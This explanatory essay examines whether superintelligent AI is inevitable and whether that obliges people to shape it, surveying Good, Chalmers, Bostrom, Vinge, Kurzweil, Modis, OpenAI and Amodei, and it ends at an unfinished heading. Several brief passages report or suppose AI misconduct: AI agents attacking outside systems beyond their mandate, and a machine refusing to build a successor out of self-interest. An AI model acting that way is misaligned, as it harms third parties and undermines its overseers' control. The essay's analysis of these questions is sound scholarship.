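# Is Superintelligent AI Inevitable, and Does That Oblige Us to Shape It?

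## What "superintelligence" and "inevitable" mean, and how the argument runs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually pictured as an AI system, that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. Many people who work on AI believe that somebody will build it, and a good number of them conclude from this that people alive today ought to help decide how it arrives. This argument combines a prediction with a duty, and a person can accept either one alone. Someone might feel sure that superintelligence will arrive in some distant century and think it no concern of anyone living now, or might put the chance at one in twenty and still think it worth years of work.

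The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Academic philosophers mostly ignored the idea for decades, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) called a shame in *The Singularity*. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argue in public about how fast AI development should go.

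### Human-level AI and superintelligence

The usual last step before superintelligence is human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI: AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the bar at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence.)

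The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) was more concrete. To qualify, an intellect had to be far ahead of the most capable people in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skill among them as well as creativity in science. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing.

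"Greatly" is the looser word. Chalmers suggested a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off like this, humans could count the AI they had built among their own tools, and no machine could ever outperform them. A system that merely matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would not meet this standard, though Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. So two people who disagree about whether superintelligence will exist by 2035 may expect the same progress in AI and disagree only about how capable a system must be to qualify.

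Chalmers proposed to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

As of December 2026, the best AI models are superhuman in many respects but, in the DeepMind group's judgement, not yet general enough to be AGI. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. AI also increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave this as the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

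### Four claims in one word

A person who calls superintelligence inevitable may be making any of four claims:

- The possibility claim: superintelligence is physically possible and within human power to build.
- The eventual claim: humans will build it at some time, if technological development continues.
- The dated claim: humans will build it within a stated number of years.
- The unstoppability claim: humans will build it whatever anyone does to prevent it.

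Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next. If the brain is a physical machine and nothing in physics forbids a better one, that supports the possibility claim, but people might still never build one. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that continued research will eventually yield every important capability that technology could provide, but granted that the conjecture would fail if people never developed some feasible technology. He added that having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

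The claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive is conditional. Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument for it. He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. An effective worldwide ban would therefore be a defeater and would not refute his argument. Someone can accept the whole argument and still think that humans are free to decide against superintelligence.

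A prediction that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date can be proved wrong. Good expected his machine by 2000, and it did not arrive. The claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually has no date attached, so no missed deadline can refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what anyone should do this decade.

People most often confuse the claim that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date with the claim that it is unstoppable. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in the same post he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. These statements are consistent. A town can expect its new bypass to open next spring even though its council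 has the power to cancel it. The forecast includes a guess about what the council will do, whereas calling the bypass unstoppable means that the council's vote would make no difference.

The clearest recent claim that AI can't be stopped is in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and thinks its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor. He argues that the recipe is simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one company declined, and that authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped. He allows only that democracies could slow down slightly if they denied their rivals advanced chips.

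By September Amodei was writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei's proposal would let training and technical progress continue at a slower pace, so he has not taken back the claim that nobody can stop AI. But he now treats its pace as something companies and governments should change, where before he had treated it as something nobody could change much. He gave new dangers as his reasons: AI that speeds up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked outside computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He did not say that slowing had become easier. That suggests "untenable" had partly meant "not worth the sacrifice", a judgment that new dangers could change.

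In November, Amodei (2026) still held in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need separate support. If stopping is undesirable, there is a reason not to stop even where it is feasible, but if it is only infeasible, people might still wish they could stop.

### From "eventually" to "now"

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects to the word "inevitable" because it covers the whole future of humanity, and over that much time almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can therefore move from the plausible claim that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now to the conclusion that we should build superintelligent AI today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since I will die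 someday, I may as well die today.

The comparison with death is a good one, and it extends a little further than Borretti takes it. Given that they will die, what people care about in their own death is almost entirely when it comes and what they get to do first. If superintelligence would end human control of the world, then most of what is at stake is whether it arrives in ten years or ten thousand, and "it will happen anyway" leaves that out.

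Borretti proposes saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. "Superintelligence is 10-inevitable" means that superintelligence is certain to arrive within ten years, a claim people can debate. Borretti thinks it is false, mainly because the frontier of AI depends on a handful of very expensive companies that governments could regulate.

Borretti's objection succeeds against people who reason straight from "eventually" to "now", but careful proponents of inevitability seldom do that. They add a premise, usually that superintelligence is close or that rivals are already building it, and their conclusion depends on it. They must state this premise to answer the objection, but the objection doesn't refute it. Testing the premise requires evidence on timing and on rivals.

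Borretti also describes how this belief affects the people who hold it. Once they put the probability at 100%, they stop considering prevention and see making the arrival go well as the only remaining task. Many people who work on AI safety reason this way, and OpenAI summarized the reasoning in a few sentences in 2023.

### The shaping argument

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever accepted that the technology might pose an existential risk and gave two reasons for building it anyway. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They wrote that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders is rising fast, and it is inherently part of the technological path we are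 on. Stopping it, they argued, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

They called stopping superintelligence "risky and difficult" rather than impossible, which is a weaker claim than that it is inevitable. On timing, they said only that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They also treated the pace as something that might be controlled. The same post floats an agreement to cap how much the most advanced AI may improve each year, and an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain size. These proposals are in some tension with the claim that stopping would be difficult, because inspectors who could enforce a limit on growth could presumably also enforce a limit of zero.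 The real obstacle to stopping may be that governments and companies would not agree to zero, rather than a lack of surveillance.

The "so" in OpenAI's conclusion skips several steps. With the gaps filled in, the shaping argument runs:

1. Humans will create superintelligence.
2. The way they create it will make a large and lasting difference.
3. People now can affect the way.
4. People ought to use such influence when the stakes are high and the cost is bearable.
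5. So people now ought to shape how humans create superintelligence.

Step 1 alone creates no duty. The next solar eclipse is certain, but nobody has a duty to shape it, because nobody can. Step 4 is the only premise that contains an "ought", and it applies to superintelligence only if steps 2 and 3 are true. Amodei defended those two steps in his November essay. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed the way the odds of a dice roll are. In his view, whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, and whether humans lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

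Step 1 is also stronger than the argument needs. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one, was reason enough to ask how people might influence the outcome. Steps 2 to 5 work much the same with "may well" in place of "will", but "will" rules out the option of not building superintelligence. If humans could refrain from building it, then preventing it would be one way of affecting its creation, and step 5 might turn out to be a duty to prevent it, as Borretti concludes. A person who wants only a duty to pay attention therefore needs only a fair probability of superintelligence, while a person who wants "shape it" to mean "build it carefully" needs something close to the claim that it is unstoppable. OpenAI's leaders were in the second position, since they were defending a decision to build.

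If step 1 is stated too strongly, however, it threatens step 3. Suppose commercial and military rivalry is so fierce that no company or country can hold back. Then it is unclear how any of them could be careful, since that also takes time and money. The usual reply is that these pressures make superintelligence inevitable but do not determine how it arrives. Bostrom, for example, conjectures that the capabilities humans eventually obtain do not depend on the short-term path of research, but that the results may depend on the order in which those capabilities arrive, on laws and customs, and on the choices of individuals and institutions.

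People who expect superintelligence within years mostly accept step 1 and argue over step 3, because they disagree about how much anyone can still change in the time left. People who expect it much later accept step 1 as a claim about what will eventually happen, but doubt that people now, rather than people nearer the event, can affect it. People who doubt that humans can build superintelligence reject step 1 because it assumes that they can. People who think humans can build it but could choose not to also reject step 1, because they deny that its development is unstoppable. Some of them distrust the source of the claim. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a narrative pushed by the same technology leaders who present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from what they are making.

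## The case that someone will eventually build it

Most arguments that humans will one day build superintelligence come from I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off a chain of ever better ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine, his term for a superintelligence, is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

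People who retell Good's argument often drop the proviso. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, replacing Good's comma with a full stop, while the computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the whole sentence. Good's claim that an explosion follows once somebody builds the machine does not depend on docility, because a disobedient machine could design a better machine as easily as an obedient one. Docility matters only for his last step, that people could then stop inventing things themselves. Without the proviso, he seems to promise this unconditionally. The condition is also awkward to meet, because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could trust its answer only if they already had it under some control.

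Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit humanity. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, one "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". He opened the paper by saying the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, but later acknowledged that it might make the human race redundant.

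Good's reasoning is weakest where it moves from what the machine could do to what would happen. He knew a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, and he answered that even a selfish machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. His answer does not address the possibility that the machine's owners would refuse.

He also had to assume that nothing stops machines at about the human level. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Isaac Newton for a small percentage more. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a footnote he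 suggested why human brains stop where they do: a bigger head might make people top-heavy, and smaller neurons might be too noisy. Limits like these wouldn't bind a machine, which can be as large as a building. Good also suggested that a brain with too many neurons could be impossible to organise, as some businesses are too big to run. That limit might apply to machines, though he found other explanations more believable.

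### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which step had failed. He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each of them holds only "absent defeaters":

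1. Humans will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries, "soon after" as within decades, and "before too long" as the sum of the two, with room for an extra century or so. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He chose centuries partly to be cautious. Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted estimates that extrapolated from computer hardware, because he thought the real bottleneck was finding the right software.

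### Why expect human-level AI at all?

Chalmers gives two independent arguments that humans can build human-level AI. In his emulation argument, the brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts obey laws. Humans will eventually be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior, and a working emulation would be an AI. One objection is that a nonphysical process helps run the brain and that no simulation could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the question settled. He also replies to philosophers who think machine intelligence is impossible for other reasons.

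In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers wrote that by 2100 scientists will more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century to add whatever structure the simulations still lack, and a third century to simulate a body and its surroundings, which runs to about 2300. He admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants estimates, but his argument depends little on speed. It would still hold if emulation arrived two hundred years later than most enthusiasts expect.

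The evolutionary argument is that people should be able to produce human intelligence much faster than evolution did, because people have foresight and evolution does not. Carl Shulman and Bostrom weakened this argument in their commentary by pointing out that our own existence is poor evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom also pointed to animals such as octopuses, in which intelligence evolved separately. These animals are better evidence, because humans would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. Chalmers agreed with both points. He gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the case on emulation,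 on the ground that one sound argument is enough.

### Getting beyond the human level

Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any human relies on an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as he observes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

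Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate emulation of a person is just a more faithful copy of that person. So although it is the method that best supports the claim that humans can build human-level AI, it doesn't directly support the claim that they can soon exceed that level. Chalmers answers that emulation would help people find another method. Researchers could study and modify emulated brains, and could run emulated scientists on faster hardware or in large groups. That seems plausible, but it depends on what those scientists would find.

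Machine learning, in which engineers build a system that learns from data or experience, makes it easier to go beyond human-level AI. Chalmers expected that engineers who reached human-level AI this way could soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Companies have improved the leading AI systems of 2026, which come from machine learning, in these same ways, so this part of his case is stronger now than when he wrote it. Someone who rejects it would have to say that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to build intelligent systems happens to stop at the human level. Chalmers considered both ideas and found neither very plausible.

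The last step, from AI+ to superintelligence, is a more precise version of Good's argument. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent by some amount δ than its creator, AI₀, which may be a human. If AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and that system can do likewise, and so on, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

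Whether repeated improvement leads to superintelligence can depend on whether the gains shrink. Suppose δ is a ratio and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, which is one of Chalmers's suggestions. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the sequence passes that level at the 49th generation. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

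Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He argues that the difference in their design ability is fairly small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance. This is some evidence that small gains in ability can have very large effects, but it comes from the human range, and the thesis is about ability far above that range. Chalmers seems to have known that this was a weak point. In his reply to commentators, he said that his arguments may depend largely on this issue and that he was mildly disappointed none of them had concentrated on it. Later writers have, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues against accelerating growth through self-improvement.

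A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested Good's reasoning by applying it to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, probably because better lessons cannot raise the limit set by a pupil's brain, whereas AI designers can redesign the system itself. That difference is real, but it has to be argued for, because Good's wording fits both cases.

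Two of Chalmers's points make the argument less dependent on proportionality, though they don't remove the dependence. One is about speed. Chalmers would count a system that did in a second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years as many levels beyond us, perhaps as far as a human is beyond a dog, even if its ideas were no deeper than theirs. Faster hardware could therefore produce something close to superintelligence even after design improvements had stopped.

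The argument can work even if "intelligence" doesn't name any single thing. It needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that programs better still, and a link between that ability and whatever we care about. The link is fairly easy to believe in for science and harder for wisdom or happiness. An explosion in programming skill might do very little for a machine's wisdom, yet by the standard definition a superintelligent machine has to exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest.

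### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers divides defeaters into circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motives. People might lack interest in the research, or someone might use laws, financial pressure or military force to prevent it. Motives could stop the work at any stage, including after humans have handed it over to AI. An AI+ might decline to build its successor because its designers made it that way, or because it saw that a successor would be bad for it. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

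The qualification weakens the conclusion more than it may seem to. In a footnote, Chalmers explains that someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. But this is true of everything people can do. Humans can paint the Eiffel Tower pink, and they will unless they don't want to or someone stops them, but that is not a forecast. Superintelligence is different because many people badly want it and are spending heavily to get it, but Chalmers's premises about brains and design do not include that fact. They support only the claim that within centuries humans, perhaps with the help of their machines, will be able to make superintelligence.

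Chalmers still has a lot to establish, because he deliberately avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, which would have made his conclusion close to trivial. If nobody can emulate a brain, or if the gains from better designers shrink away, his argument fails, because neither obstacle counts as a defeater.

The philosopher Prinz (2013), one of the commentators, describes superintelligence on this argument as "likely, but not quite inevitable". He suspected that humans might destroy themselves first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied that they might or might not, and that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. He came closest to inevitability when he considered a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems. A proponent might say that such a system would be enough to overcome everyone else's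 reluctance. Chalmers thought this might well be correct if it were the first AI+ to exist. If others came before it, they might be able to keep it in check.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any theory of intelligence. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that unless people more or less give up research and development, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

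He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they work on it. Or an important capability might require one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though science in general continues. For superintelligence, the first would mean that the problem is too hard for us, and the second describes a permanent ban.

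Bostrom doubts that a technology can stay neglected, because neglect gets harder to sustain as the rest of science advances. If governments withhold funding from a line of research for a century, instruments will still improve, and somebody may find an indirect way to the same result. Or the neglected route may become so easy that even a tiny effort is enough. He therefore thinks the capabilities people eventually develop don't depend on which research they fund first. This argument applies fairly well to AI, which relies on general-purpose computers that people will keep improving for other reasons. It is less convincing for technologies that need something rare and conspicuous, because general progress may not remove that need.

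The conjecture is much milder than technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along. Bostrom accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or might not happen at all, with only a slow trickle of invention instead. He also denies that the distant future must be harder to predict than the near future. Someone may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but still know that she will have reached her destination after five. The conjecture leaves open how people will use a capability and how it will affect them, so a person can accept all of it and believe that the capabilities humanity ends up with are fixed, while nearly everything people care about once they have them is undecided.

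Whether the conjecture implies that someone will build superintelligence depends on what counts as the capability. A country can own a bomb for decades and never drop it. Similarly, if the capability is knowing how to build superintelligence, people could have it and never use it, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one. If the capability is solving problems that no human could solve, people don't have it until something superintelligent exists, though that need not be a computer. Chalmers and Vinge both discuss ways to enhance human brains, and Good thought that if machines reached a limit, the main hope lay in selectively breeding people.

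### Claims of destiny

Some writers go further and drop the conditions, and Vinge came close to doing so when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He accepted that it might be impossible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off before the Singularity occurred. But he denied that people could choose to prevent it. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument therefore leaves little room for "disinclination" and "active prevention", which Chalmers lists as likely defeaters.

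Vinge called the Singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but added that people would still initiate it and might be able to choose the initial conditions. Many people in AI draw the same conclusion today. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest one, and admitted that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

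*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit of predicting the future from a rising curve to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 noticed how regularly coal extraction doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or earlier. The paper also credits Vinge with the first published statement that the Singularity is inevitable, in 1983. He said at the time that the technical process behind it could not yet be predicted and was not important.

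Kurzweil made the most ambitious attempt to turn exponential technological progress into a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people expect the future to be much like the present, and estimated that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But each technology builds on the ones before it, so the next curve is steeper and overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. He has called the outcome our "destiny". On this reading, his law is a trend that proves the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025),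 an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, puts it.

A trend cannot prove that superintelligent AI is inevitable. Computer chips improved steadily for decades because companies kept paying for research and new factories, and customers kept buying the results. The trend resulted from those decisions and can't show what would have happened if people had decided otherwise, so it is weak evidence that their decisions make no difference.

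### Do the curves flatten?

Theodore Modis has pressed a different objection for years. His early research on measuring complexity supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In his view, everything that grows under competition eventually meets a natural limit, as an animal population does, so technological progress as a whole follows an S-curve, just as its parts do. The growth Kurzweil takes for an endless exponential would be the steep middle of that curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off.

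They can't easily settle this by looking at the data, because an S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. The usual S-curve has the form L·x/(1+x), where L is the ceiling and x grows exponentially with time. While x is small, this is almost the same as L·x, which is a pure exponential. When the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1% higher than the S-curve. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% higher, and at the halfway point it is double. With ordinary measurement noise, someone on the early part of the curve has almost no way to tell how high the ceiling is or whether one exists.

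Modis's own record illustrates the problem. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had offered his figure as notional, so it would be unfair to make too much of the error. But a share of the population is an easy case for his method, since it can't exceed 100%. Human history has no such obvious maximum, and anyone who fits an S-curve to it assumes in advance that a limit exists.

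Even if Modis is right that growth must stop, it may reach superintelligence first. Michael Bess's reply to Kurzweil, *Appendix L*, compares exponential growth to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, which always ends because it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. That is a good reason to reject endless growth, but a bomb whose chain reaction stops can still destroy a city. A limit would rule out superintelligence only if it were not far above the human level, and fitting an S-curve to past progress does not show where the limit is. Chalmers also accepts that physics limits how intelligent a system can be, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the maximum.

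### Strong and weak versions

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is certain. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if certain conditions hold. They also divide skeptics into two groups. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, believe in long-range forecasting but predict a different curve. Strong skeptics think nobody can make meaningful predictions about technology over such long periods, or that it isn't worth trying.

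By this standard Chalmers belongs with the weak transformationalists. Good does too, because although he was sure an intelligence explosion would follow once the machine existed, he called the machine itself only "more probable than not" in his century. Fisher and Severini place Sam Altman among the strong, citing a 2021 essay that called the coming future "unstoppable". Two years later Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote only that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, so the same person can move between the strong and weak versions.

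Fisher and Severini suspect that people's confidence in weak versions of the inevitability claim comes from the strong versions. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on expert surveys instead. But people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer such surveys, and roughly two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. If the experts had absorbed Kurzweil's outlook, Bostrom was relying on it indirectly.

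This complaint about dates is fair, but it weakens the conditional arguments much less. Chalmers uses no survey and refuses to extrapolate from hardware, and Bostrom's conjecture requires only that research doesn't stop. Fisher and Severini say that to believe human-level AI is on the horizon, a person must accept that intelligence outside biology is feasible, that history will go on working much as it has, and that progress will stay exponential. Someone who believes only that humans will build it eventually doesn't need exponential progress, because slow progress would also get there as long as it didn't converge on a limit first.

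Fisher and Severini also warn that believing human-level AI is inevitable can help make it so, because people who are convinced that someone will build it have a strong reason to be first. They argue that if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### How long a refusal would have to last

There is a good case that superintelligent AI is possible. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, and nobody has given a strong reason to think it is the only kind of system that can, or the best. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence is less certain because it relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. However, simply running human-level AI faster might get much of the way to superintelligence.

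The claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence follows only if people keep trying. Because the claim has no deadline, a refusal to build it would have to last indefinitely to make the claim false, and Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed for that long. Suppose that a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and that a failure leads to superintelligence. The ban then has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If Bostrom is right that neglected technologies get easier to develop, the yearly risk would grow and the ban would be even less likely to last. But the risk might instead fall as governments learned to enforce the ban, and if it fell fast enough, the ban could have a good chance of lasting forever. Nobody knows whether the risk would rise or fall, so it is reasonable, but not certain, to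 expect that someone will eventually build superintelligence.

The same sum shows why the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence is no evidence that it can't be stopped. A ban that fails after two hundred years has still prevented superintelligence for everyone alive when it began. The argument also doesn't give a date. Chalmers's premises are compatible with superintelligence in 2030 or in 2300, and Good's similar premises were compatible with 1978, his guess in the 1962 paper. Of the writers here, Vinge argues most directly that people could not stop superintelligence if they tried, and he bases this on competition among companies and states. A person could accept everything Chalmers says about brains and machines and still reject Vinge's claim about how rivals behave.

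## People who expect it within years

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom left open when superintelligence would arrive, but many people who build or study AI now give a date, and some say 2027. In July 2026 Sam Altman said that we are already "in the singularity". In November Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all" and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Most people who worry about such disasters expect the worst dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

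Altman's remark is hard to judge because "singularity" has a strict meaning and a loose one. In mathematics it is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that exponential growth never reaches such a point. Hyperbolic growth does, because its rate rises with the quantity itself. If such a quantity takes a year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. People also use the word loosely for any very fast take-off, and Altman presumably meant that AI has begun to speed up its own development. There is evidence for that, some of it from his own company, but it shows a smaller effect than his phrase suggests.

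People who expect superintelligence within years mostly argue in two stages. Companies will soon automate AI research, and automated research will then improve AI much faster than people could. The AI Futures Project has defined milestones along the way:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
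- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence comes after all three. A headline about 2027 may concern any of them, so it matters which one the forecaster had in mind.

### Four routes beyond human-level AI

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, several of which could operate at once. It leaves aside the question of when human-level AI will arrive.

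One route to superintelligence is to give human-level AI far more computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computing. Together these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that companies can run today, they could run more copies than there are people.

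The spending trend is the least likely to last. If spending on hardware kept growing 2.5 times a year for a decade, it would end up almost ten thousand times as high, which the world economy could hardly afford. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

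Another route is a paradigm shift, in which researchers find a new method to replace today's. It matters most if today's methods reach their natural limits, which the DeepMind group thinks could happen by the end of the decade.

Superintelligence might also emerge from many copies of an AI working together. People can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can pool what each learns afterwards. Genewein and colleagues count millions of cooperating instances as one system, and define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts, so a large enough collective might qualify even if no single copy were brilliant.

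The remaining route is recursive improvement, Good's intelligence explosion, which could produce hyperbolic growth for a while. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow that growth long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows at what level those frictions begin.

How much this matters depends on how computing power turns into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to computing, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues don't settle which is right, but they conclude that continued acceleration over the next years "cannot be ruled out". That supports taking a near date seriously, but it is far from a prediction of one.

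### How long a task AI can finish

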